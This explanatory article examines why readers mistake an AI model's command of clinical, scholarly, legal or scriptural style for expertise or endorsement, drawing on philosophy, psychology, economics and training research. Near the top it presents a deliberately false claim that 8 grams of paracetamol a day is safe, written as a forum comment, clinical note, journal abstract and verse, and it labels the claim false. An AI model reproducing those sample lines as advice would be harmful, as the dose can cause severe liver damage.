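# When an AI model's command of a professional or sacred style is mistaken for authority or endorsement

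## What does it mean to mistake a style for authority or endorsement?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT. These programs can write in almost any established style, including those of medicine, law, science and scripture, whether or not the content is true. Readers use style as a clue to who is speaking and how far to believe them. When a model writes the text, this clue can mislead them in two ways. They may think the text has the backing of an expert or officeholder when it doesn't, or they may mistake an imitation that somebody requested for the model's own opinion.

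Consider a false claim about a common painkiller: that a healthy adult can safely take 8 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams, and twice that can cause severe liver damage. A model could put the claim in any of these forms:

- A forum comment: "8g a day is fine honestly, did it for two weeks when my back went and nothing happened"
- A clinical note: "Paracetamol 2 g PO QDS, max 8 g/24 h. No hepatic risk factors. Pt aware. Review 2/52."
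- A journal abstract: "Healthy adults (n = 212) received paracetamol 8 g/day for 14 days. Liver enzymes did not differ from placebo (p = 0.48)."
- A scriptural verse: "Eight grams shall the afflicted take between dawn and dawn, and no harm shall come nigh them."

There was no patient, trial or prophet, and the dose is equally wrong in all four versions, but each style implies a different source. Most readers will discount the comment because it seems to come from a stranger with one bad back. The note's abbreviations ("PO" for by mouth, "QDS" for four times a day) suggest a clinician who examined a patient and could lose a licence over a bad dose. Readers of the abstract imagine a research team, a comparison group and reviewers who checked the numbers. The verse offers no evidence, but its form implies a revelation or a tradition, and believers don't ask for statistical evidence from such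 sources.

A register is the vocabulary, grammar and layout typical of a setting or profession. Linguists can predict much of a text's register from its subject, the relationship between the people involved and the channel they use. Readers do the reverse, inferring from the register the situation that produced it. This works fairly well with human writers, because people mostly learn the shorthand of a hospital ward, for example, by working on one. In *Bullshit Genres*, the linguistic anthropologist Gershon (2023) calls ChatGPT a "genre machine" and borrows the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's idea that every genre evokes a type of person. In genre imitation, where a text has a recognised form because someone asked for that form, readers still imagine that type of person, even though no such person need exist.

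The way a model produces text explains how this can happen. A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it estimates a probability for each possible next one,

P(next token | all the tokens before it),

and the program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "Once upon a time", which a model might continue with "there was a fierce dragon". In a chat, the program feeds the model the whole conversation so far, laid out like a theatre script with tags for the speakers, and the model continues the script. The probabilities come from training on a vast body of human writing, which developers follow with further training that shapes tone as well as content. None of this makes the output unreliable as such. A model that predicts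 medical text well will often state the right dose. But the procedure can produce the shorthand of an examination without any examination, a gap that *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes as a mismatch between a statistical function and "the surface persona of a counselor".

The two mistakes can occur separately, and correcting one would not correct the other. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the paracetamol verse as a joke and posts a screenshot. One reader takes it for a real passage from some holy book and doesn't think about the model. Another knows that a chatbot wrote it and concludes that the chatbot believes 8 grams is safe.

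They can also reinforce each other. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people take the form of language as evidence of understanding. On their account, seeing a mind in the system makes it possible to defer to it, and believing that it knows more gives people a reason to. This is more an argument than a finding. Among other evidence, they cite a figure that fewer than 1% of searchers click through from Google's AI-written search summaries to check the source. This shows that few readers check, but not how much they believe, since people skip footnotes in books too.

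### Knowledge and office

The clinical note's style suggests both a doctor's knowledge and a doctor's legal authority, which are different things. A retired doctor may know the right dose but have no power to prescribe it, and a licensed doctor's prescription can be legally valid even when the dose is wrong.

Epistemic authority is the standing of a source whose word is a good reason to believe something, because the source is more likely to be right than the reader. The most discussed account is by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski says I am justified in treating another person's belief as authoritative if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working the matter out myself. In a variant, I judge which belief would better survive my own later reflection. Where the condition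 holds, the authority's belief replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them, a claim known as the pre-emption thesis.

Whether a source is an authority for someone depends on how much that person already knows. Suppose a source answers 90 out of 100 dosing questions correctly. A parent who would get 60 right unaided has good reason to defer to it, but a pharmacist who would get 98 right does not. The source's vocabulary matters only as evidence of its accuracy, and that evidence is only as strong as the link between sounding expert and being right.

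The source doesn't need a mind, either. Zagzebski counts thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense, according to Baril's review of her book *Epistemic Authority*. Believing something because someone tells you so also requires trust in the speaker's sincerity, not only their accuracy. A thermometer has no sincerity to trust, and people don't think it holds views. A model could likewise earn epistemic authority on drug doses by being right about them, but that wouldn't show whether it endorses what it writes.

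Philosophers do take the possibility seriously. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities on the strength of demonstrated reliability, but rejects full pre-emption for them. Users should weigh the output together with their own reasons, and should suspend or reconsider their deference in four cases:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain
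- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

Every item on the list concerns track record or evidence. Writing like a cardiologist does not give a general chatbot a validated domain in cardiology. Lange also thinks errors are harder to spot in AI systems than in human experts, because the systems do not hesitate or show self-doubt.

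The philosopher Rico Hauswald uses a looser standard. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises his argument that AI can function as an epistemic authority because users relate to it much as laypeople relate to human experts, in that it knows more than they do, they cannot follow how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it. Only the knowledge is a reason to trust it, since patients also defer to a successful quack whose reasoning they cannot follow.

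Institutional authority comes from an office, a licence, an ordination or a place in a canon. In *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu writes that "[a]uthority comes to language from outside", and that philosophers were wrong to look for the power of words in the words themselves. The skeptron, the staff handed to whoever is about to address the assembly in Homer, symbolises this outside authority. An authoritative utterance needs a speaker with the licence to make it, a legitimate situation and the legitimate form. The philosopher J. L. Austin had imagined a passer-by who smashes the bottle against a new ship and names it the *Mr Stalin*. The passer-by uses the correct formula, but the ship does not get a new name because nobody chose this person to name it.

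Bourdieu's main evidence is a collection of complaints by French Catholics about changes to the liturgy. Some concern the wording of prayers, but most concern other things, such as a layperson bringing the sacrament in a powder compact or a chaplain who wanted to say mass over a dining table. For these believers, the right words did not make up for the wrong person or place.

By this standard, a model supplies the legitimate form but doesn't meet the other conditions. It can't prescribe treatment by writing a clinical note, and the verse it writes isn't part of any canon. The imitation can still do harm. Bourdieu also held that the language of authority works only when the people it governs collaborate by recognising the speaker as entitled to speak, and people can grant that recognition by mistake. For example, a pharmacist who fails to spot a forged prescription will still hand over the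 tablets, even though the prescription has no legal force.

In religion, the two kinds of authority are hard to separate. Zagzebski's larger aim is to show that believing on authority can be rational even for people who value their autonomy, and one of her cases is the teaching authority of the Catholic Church. For a believer who accepts that argument, a text's place in the canon is itself a reason to think it true. A convincing imitation of scripture then appears to have both kinds of authority.

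### Who stands behind the words?

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman separates three roles that the word "speaker" covers. The animator physically produces the utterance, the author selects the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. Different people fill them when a clerk reads a deposition aloud, or when an interpreter translates a politician's speech that an aide wrote. In the second case, the interpreter is the animator, the politician is the principal, and the aide wrote the original but need not believe it.

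When a model produces text, the animator is clearly the software that puts the words on the screen. The model is at least part author because it chooses the wording, though the user may have chosen the sentiments. The principal is harder to identify.

Sometimes AI-written text plainly has a principal, a person who stands behind what it says. Larsen (2024), in *Når ChatGPT tager ordet*, had three people use ChatGPT to draft an email for a fictional situation and then interviewed them. They insisted the message reflected their views, and one said that the tool's user is the one who makes the email. When they imagined sending it, they admitted the phrasing did not sound like them. ChatGPT had therefore taken over much of the authorship, while the human remained the principal. Three interviews cannot show how common this is, but the case is clear because a person read the text, approved it and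 would have sent it under their own name.

In other cases, nobody approves the text. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about paracetamol and reads the reply. The user has only asked a question, so is not committed to the answer, and the company that runs the chatbot has not read it. Whether the model could be the principal depends partly on what it takes to make a claim. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements. The outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to impose sanctions on the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but hold that it fails the second. On their view, a model can still produce assertions on a human's behalf, as in Larsen's emails.

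Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating humans as the parties behind a chatbot's speech does not close the responsibility gap, although making the owners answerable is a common way to try. In Löhr's view, responsibility seems to fit the chatbot best, so either chatbots do not really speak or people must broaden their notion of responsibility. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues instead that models make no commitments and that humans alone remain accountable, however capable the models become.

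These positions disagree about where responsibility should go, but they all pose a problem for the reader of the paracetamol note. The note's register suggests that a doctor is vouching for it, though nobody in this debate proposes holding a doctor responsible. The verse adds a complication because the person who asked for it wanted a performance, and performers don't normally vouch for their lines.

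### When trust is badly founded

Trust in a text is unwarranted when it would be just as high if the content were false. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines warranted trust more exactly, by its cause. A user's trust in a system is warranted if changing how trustworthy the system is would change that trust. If the user trusts the system because of its interface, making its predictions worse would not affect the trust, so the trust is unwarranted. A professional register can have the same effect as an attractive interface, because a model can keep the register while the content gets worse.

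The simple version of the test has to be applied carefully to single answers, because someone who relies on a good thermometer will also, quite reasonably, believe its one faulty reading in a thousand. What matters is whether they would stop relying on it if faulty readings became common. A reader who believes an abstract because it contains a p-value would keep believing even if false abstracts became common, since a model can put a p-value in every abstract.

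Researchers can test for this by measuring discernment, which is how much more readers believe true content than false content. Suppose that readers rate dosing claims from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). When the claims appear as forum comments, the true ones average 60 and the false ones 35, so discernment is 25. When the same claims appear as journal abstracts, the averages are 85 and 80, so discernment is 5. The abstract style raised belief in the true claims by 25 points and in the false ones by 45, so a study that tested only true claims would make the style look helpful.

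Those numbers are invented, but real readers can tell true news from false fairly well. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effects from 67 experimental articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They were also better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, so excessive doubt was a problem too. The gap may not be as large for drug doses, because most people know enough about politics and current events to help them judge a headline, but few know the toxic dose of paracetamol. Readers have to rely more on style when they are less able to check the content.

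A reader can have high trust in a true answer for bad reasons. If the model writes the same abstract, with the same invented trial, but gives the correct limit of 4 grams, the reader believes it and comes to no harm. But the belief still rests on a trial that never took place, and the reader would have taken 8 grams on the same grounds. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that trust has to be caused by trustworthiness, not merely coincide with it. It also warns against unwarranted distrust. A reader who judges by register will scroll past a forum comment that gives the correct limit in lower case and with a spelling mistake, even though it may be the best advice on the page.

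## Why does polished or technical language sound true?

A reader who believes the journal abstract and scrolls past the correct forum comment is treating the form of a text as evidence of its truth. One explanation is that well-presented text is easier to take in, and people mistake that feeling of ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, for accuracy. Fluency explains some cases well, but it doesn't easily explain the clinical note about paracetamol, which most patients would find hard to read and many would find impressive. Experiments on fluency and experiments on jargon seem to conflict, and reconciling them takes some work.

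### Ease and repetition

*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether legibility affects how true a statement seems. In the study, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easier to read against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged a statement true more often when its colour made it easy to read.

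Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that text contrast had a small effect on belief, 0.13 standard deviations, and the effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies with high-contrast and low-contrast text. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them.

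The evidence on repetition is much firmer. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and later rate the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. They rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 such studies and found an increase of 0.39 standard deviations between ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, and a difference of 0.53 between repeated and new statements.

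Those averages were probably a little high. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found signs that small studies with null results were missing from the literature. Their corrected average was 0.37. At that size, a repeated statement picked at random would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time. Knowing the subject gives little protection, although repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. Eight grams of paracetamol doesn't sound implausible to someone who has never read the leaflet, so seeing the figure a second time would probably make it more believable.

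*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people thought an aphorism was more likely to be true when it rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when it had the same meaning but didn't rhyme ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly"). The paper also describes a mechanism that could apply to whole genres. After seeing many strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, people recognise new strings more quickly if they follow the same grammar. Somebody who has read hundreds of abstracts might likewise find the next one easy to read because it has the usual structure, even if the trial it describes is new to them. Reber and Unkelbach noted a lack of research on whether familiar structure increases belief, so it is plausible but not well tested that a familiar professional style makes claims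 seem truer.

### Why the cue often works

Christian Unkelbach argues that people learn to associate ease with truth because statements that are easy to process really are true more often than not. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach first showed people obviously true and obviously false statements. For one group, the true statements were always easy to read and the false ones hard to read. For the other group, this was reversed. Both groups then judged obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group tended to believe the claims that were easy to read, as people usually do, but the second group had learned from the short training phase to associate ease with falsehood and tended to believe the claims that were hard to read.

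The second group's new habit carried over from colour to repetition, so they trusted statements they had not seen before. Silva and colleagues found no such transfer when they varied colour and repetition at the same time. They also found it harder to train people to distrust repeated statements than legible ones, perhaps because repetition has been the better guide to truth over people's lives and one laboratory session can't outweigh that experience.

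Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to work out when the cue is worth using. The probability that a statement is true, given that it feels easy, is

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)].

They consider only statements that a person has already come across, and they assume that meeting a statement makes it easier to process whether or not it is true. P(easy | true) then equals P(easy | false), so the probability that an easy statement is true is just P(true), the share of statements the person has met that are true. If that share is above one half, people who lean towards believing easy statements will be right more often than chance.

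Reber and Unkelbach expect well over half of familiar statements to be true. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones, so the true version is repeated most often. Suppose that 90% of familiar statements are true and a person accepts 60% of them, whether true or false, which is close to the rate in one of Unkelbach's experiments. The person is then right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

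This is a modest defence of the habit. Because the two terms drop out, a person can't use ease to tell which familiar statements are false. Ease raises belief in true and false statements alike. The accuracy comes entirely from the people and publications that supplied the statements. Someone who reads mainly a good encyclopedia can reasonably trust what feels familiar, but the same habit will mislead someone whose main source is usually wrong.

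### Obscure language that impresses

If ease produces belief, difficult language should produce doubt. Several experiments seem to show the opposite.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which explained nothing. The 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course rated bad explanations higher when they included this material. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations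 lower when they included it.

This result has held up fairly well. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran an online version with 430 people and again found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of explanations mainly among the less expert. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. But the effect didn't appear in their classroom version, which 887 students took between 2008 and 2022. There, the good explanation without neuroscience got the highest ratings. The classroom version used explanations of only one finding, the curse of knowledge, and in the online study ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

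The appeal of neuroscience in an explanation may not depend on technical vocabulary. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) asked people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. People picked the good one on 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain, but on only 51.7% when only the bad one did. In a further experiment, some people read explanations full of terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", while others read plain versions that mentioned "brain scans". Both kinds did better than explanations without neuroscience, but the jargon gave no further advantage.

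Mathematics can have a similar effect. Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts. Eriksson had added a sentence to one abstract with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in the new context. People tended to rate that abstract higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

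Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, asked people to rate the profundity of sentences with no intended meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. The sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from websites that put fashionable spiritual words together at random. The average rating in the first study was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. People who did worse on tests of reflective thinking tended to give higher ratings. But people can find a sentence profound without believing it, and it is hard to say what believing a sentence like this would involve.

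In the most famous case, *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to speak on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on the subject, and coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, delivered with warmth and jokes. The 55 people who saw it, live or on film, were mostly educators and mental health professionals, and most of their ratings were favourable. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original film to students and again got good ratings. They also asked whether the students thought they had learned anything, a question missing from the first study. The students had enjoyed the lecture, but on the whole they didn't think they had learned from it.

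In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber gives a theoretical account of how obscurity could help a speaker. He starts from the idea that listeners expect what people tell them to be worth the effort of understanding. If they already trust a speaker but can't make sense of the words, they may conclude that the meaning is deep enough to justify the difficulty, and admire the speaker for it. Followers also see one another's respect and take it as further evidence of depth. The account depends on that initial trust, because without it listeners have no reason to think that a speaker they can't understand is deep.

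### When long words backfire

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) found that difficult writing makes its author look less intelligent. The first experiment used application essays for graduate study in English literature. When Oppenheimer replaced ordinary words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus, readers were less willing to admit the applicants. In another experiment, people read one of two translations of a passage by Descartes, and those who read the more cumbersome one thought the author less intelligent. This happened whether or not they knew the author was Descartes, which counts somewhat against Sperber's argument about reputation, since few writers have a greater one. Simplifying a dissertation abstract made its author seem more intelligent.

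Much of the conflict disappears when we look at what was difficult in each experiment. The sentence about frontal lobes and "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" are both easy to read, and Dr Fox was an entertaining speaker. In each case, the audience could follow the words without much effort but had little means of checking whether they had any substance. Oppenheimer instead took content that readers could judge for themselves and made the sentences laborious. People may therefore be impressed by text that reads smoothly and shows signs of expertise, and put off by text that is needlessly hard to read.

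This reading fits the finding that plain talk of the brain worked as well as jargon. It also fits the finding that the people who resisted the brain scans and the equation were mostly those with the expertise to see that these were irrelevant. A proper test would need to vary reading difficulty, technical content and the speaker's reputation together, and none of these experiments did. They also measured different things, including satisfaction, research quality, profundity and intelligence, but hardly ever truth. The neuroscience effect has the best replication record. Eriksson's result rests on one experiment with two abstracts, and Oppenheimer's individual experiments were small.

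The clinical note remains a difficult case. "PO QDS" is hard to read, but a patient has no reason to think it needlessly so, because doctors do write like that to each other. The patient may even take the abbreviations as a sign that the note is genuine and meant for a colleague. An ordinary chatbot answer, by contrast, usually combines clear sentences with a few technical terms, the mixture that did well in the neuroscience experiments. Researchers have since tested directly whether wrong answers of this kind persuade people.

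### Legal language as a mark of authority

Even lawyers find legal prose difficult to read. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, compared laws with six other kinds of English writing and found far more complex sentence structures in the laws. A typical example is the centre-embedded clause, which separates a sentence's subject from its verb, as in "Any person who, having consumed alcohol, operates a vehicle shall be guilty of an offence."

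Researchers tested two explanations for why laws are convoluted. The "copy-and-edit" hypothesis is that laws become convoluted by accident, as drafters take an existing text and squeeze in new conditions. The "magic spell" hypothesis is that convoluted grammar signals that a text changes what people may do, much as rhymes and archaic words often set spells apart from ordinary speech. In two experiments with 286 participants, people wrote more convoluted prose when drafting official laws than when writing unofficial legal texts with equally complex content. Editing an existing document did not lead to more convoluted writing than starting from scratch.

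So people with no legal training use difficult grammar when they want to sound official. In Bourdieu's terms, they supply the legitimate form that goes with an office. But this is evidence about writers, and it doesn't show that readers obey or believe a law more because its grammar is difficult. *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers, suggests that professional readers don't need difficult grammar. Lawyers rated contracts in plain English as just as enforceable as contracts in legalese, thought clients were more likely to sign them, and understood and remembered them better.

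Anyone can imitate the grammar of a law. People judge knowledge by signals that used to be harder to imitate because they took effort to produce.

### When good writing was expensive

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act that takes time and effort can reveal something an employer can't observe. Suppose able workers produce goods worth 2, other workers produce goods worth 1, and nobody can tell them apart at an interview. Employers offer 2 to anyone with a qualification and 1 to anyone without it. The time and effort of getting the qualification is equivalent to losing 0.75 for an able worker and 1.5 for another worker, who finds the course harder. An able worker who gets it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. Another worker would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't get it. The qualification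 therefore identifies the able workers even if the course taught them nothing.

Employers can learn from the qualification because it costs some workers more than others. When that difference leads only some workers to get it, economists call the result a separating equilibrium. If a new way of cheating lowers the cost to 0.1 for everybody, all the workers will get the qualification and employers will learn nothing from it. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium.

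*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to prose. Articulate writing used to take education and editing, which made it a sign of competence, though an imperfect one. With generative AI, it takes almost no effort. The argument fits technical language particularly well, because people used to learn it slowly and picked up some facts along the way.

A calculation shows how much a reader could once learn from polish, and how much they stand to lose. Suppose that half of the authors on some medical topic are experts, and that 90% of the experts and 20% of the others write polished prose. Now suppose that AI allows the others to write as well as the experts do. Out of 100 authors:

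| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who write polished prose (of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| Others who write polished prose (of 50) | 10 | 45 |
| All authors of polished prose | 55 | 90 |
| Share of these who are experts | 82% | 50% |

Before AI, 45 of the 55 polished writers were experts, so a reader who noticed the polish could raise their estimate that the author was an expert from 50% to about 82%. Clumsy prose was informative too, because only 5 of the 45 clumsy writers were experts. Once AI lets non-experts write polished prose as often as experts do, polish leaves the estimate at 50%. If only 60% of non-experts wrote polished prose with AI, the estimate would be 45/75, or 60%.

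The early reader was sensible to judge by style, because experts were four and a half times as likely as others to write well. It is a mistake to keep judging this way after that ratio has changed. A reader who does so will be 82% confident that someone who writes well is an expert, even when half of the people who write well know nothing special about the subject.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured a change of this kind on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs by sending written proposals. A proposal that responded closely to the job description used to show that the applicant had read it and made an effort. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched its job. They found that employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored proposals before language models became available, but not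 afterwards.

Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market to simulate hiring when written proposals carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The comparison with the paracetamol abstract is imperfect because Galdin and Silbert scored the proposals for tailoring, not polish. But the study shows that readers can stop relying on a cue. Employers on the site hire repeatedly and find out whether the work was good, while a patient who reads one answer about a painkiller may get no such feedback, or may get it in the form of liver damage.

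### Other ways to vet a source

Style is only one of the things people consider when deciding whether to believe a stranger. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus considers five common methods for making that decision and argues that chatbots make all of them harder to use, at least to some degree.

Magnus borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field, and contributory expertise, which is roughly the ability to do the work. The two tend to go together in humans but need not in a chatbot, so Magnus objects to judging a chatbot by its style.

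Another method is to ask whether the source has authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any, because it has a model of discourse but no independent model of the world, and therefore no concern for truth. A thermometer can be an authority in Zagzebski's sense without any concern for truth, so this argument goes too far. Magnus's better point is that a chatbot's accuracy is hard to establish. It varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and the company may change the system between conversations. A user can't apply one error rate to every answer, as they could with a thermometer. This is a reason to test a chatbot on a defined set of questions, which Lange also requires before anyone defers to it.

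Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible, which still works for rejecting nonsense. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing any philosophy. But plausibility is a weaker reason to accept an answer from a chatbot than from a person, because a person who is only guessing will often sound unsure. Magnus thinks that a chatbot's expressions of confidence or doubt have no such connection to what it is claiming. Researchers can measure how far that is true of particular models.

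A more careful reader might test the source on questions they can already answer. This works well with human experts, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. It is less reliable with a chatbot, whose competence need not have the same boundaries as a person's. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 gave Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic related to the thesis, and then gave false answers about the thesis itself. The earlier discussion made matters worse. When asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but after a discussion of inductive risk it produced several paragraphs. Later models may well handle this question, but a chatbot's correct answer about the dose of ibuprofen is still weaker evidence about paracetamol than the same answer from a pharmacist.

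The remaining method is to compare several sources. Asking the same chatbot twice, or asking a second one, helps less than it seems to, because they may share the same errors. Checking a chatbot's answer against a traditional reference work is much safer, but Magnus wonders why anyone who plans to do that should consult the chatbot at all. One answer is that finding a source and judging it are separate tasks. A chatbot can save a worried parent time by pointing them to the right page of a medicine leaflet, and the parent can then read the dose in the leaflet itself, for which the manufacturer is answerable.

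## How do models learn to sound like experts?

A language model can learn the style of a medicine leaflet from any leaflet, but it can learn the maximum dose of a particular drug only from documents that state it. Training therefore gives a model far more practice in the style than in most of the facts. Later training gives the model a default voice that tends to be formal, and can reward answers for impressing people who cannot check them.

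### Style repeats more often than facts

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The penalty for each token is

loss = −ln P(actual next token),

which is close to 0 when the model gave the token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one.

Suppose a model's training text includes 100,000 clinical notes that use the abbreviation "PO", and one document that records a rare interaction between two drugs. If training raises the probability of "PO" from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls by about 2.2 in every note. If it raises the probability of the right drug name from 0.001 to 0.9, the loss falls by about 6.8, but only in one document. Learning the abbreviation therefore reduces the total loss about 32,000 times as much as learning the interaction.

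Those numbers are invented, but real models show the same tendency. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that models answered a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents covered it. The usual dose limit for paracetamol appears in many documents, so a model will probably get it right. For a drug that doctors rarely prescribe, the same model can write an equally fluent note with the wrong dose, and the reader can't tell from the style which note is correct.

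The choice of training text also matters, because developers have drawn heavily on web pages, books and encyclopedias, where published prose is better represented than everyday talk. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) raises the possibility that, when expressing obligation, a model trained on such text might use "must" and "cannot" about as often as people do, but underuse "have to" and "can't".

### One voice or many?

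A model that has only been through pretraining, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it to answer by giving it examples of requests and good replies, a stage called instruction tuning. Nearly all chatbots run on instruction-tuned models.

To see how this changes a model's prose, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the models' text with what the human author wrote next, counting 66 features, such as word length and passive verbs, from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

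GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used present participial clauses ("The drug blocks the enzyme, reducing inflammation") 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. Both features pack a lot of information into a sentence. The model also used certain words often, such as "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre.

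Models seem to learn this style largely through instruction tuning. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most features of style about as often as people do, while the instruction-tuned versions wrote in the same dense, noun-heavy style as GPT-4o. This style still differs from scientific prose, which is known for passives that leave out who did something ("the samples were heated"). GPT-4o used these only about half as often as people did.

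Whether models can escape this voice depends on the model and the register. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models. They told the chat models that the continuation didn't need to be factually correct as long as it fitted stylistically, so the test measured only genre imitation. They scored the texts on Biber's six dimensions, one of which runs from "involved" writing, such as personal letters, to "informational" writing, such as reports. Most models shifted the texts towards the informational end. The base version of Llama 3.1, however, matched an author's style about as closely as the two halves of the author's own text matched each other.

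Milička and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continued text and one tuned for chat. The chat version's fiction differed greatly from the other's, but its journalism and academic writing hardly differed. If that holds more widely, a chatbot's default style is already close to the styles readers associate with expertise, and further from those of a novelist or a friend.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) found similar results with seven open models in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*. They described a situation to the models, such as a conversation between particular people, and left them to infer the appropriate register. They then measured how much each model's texts differed from a collection of human texts, and how much two human collections differed from each other. No model came within the human range in any of the five registers. Conversation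 was much harder for the models than how-to articles, larger models were not reliably better, and showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only a little. In every register, all seven models used longer words than people did.

An older experiment found even less flexibility. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5 for student essays and Wikipedia entries. Its essays resembled human Wikipedia entries more than human essays. With a different prompt, its texts varied more, but still less than the human texts.

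Models change register on request, but imperfectly, and they tend towards dense, formal prose. When they imitate the language of particular social groups, the result is often "approximation or caricature", according to *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026). These flaws do little to protect readers. A program that counts participles can distinguish model prose from human prose quite reliably, but a patient reading a clinical note has nothing to compare it with, and an exaggerated imitation of a doctor may sound more authentic than a real doctor.

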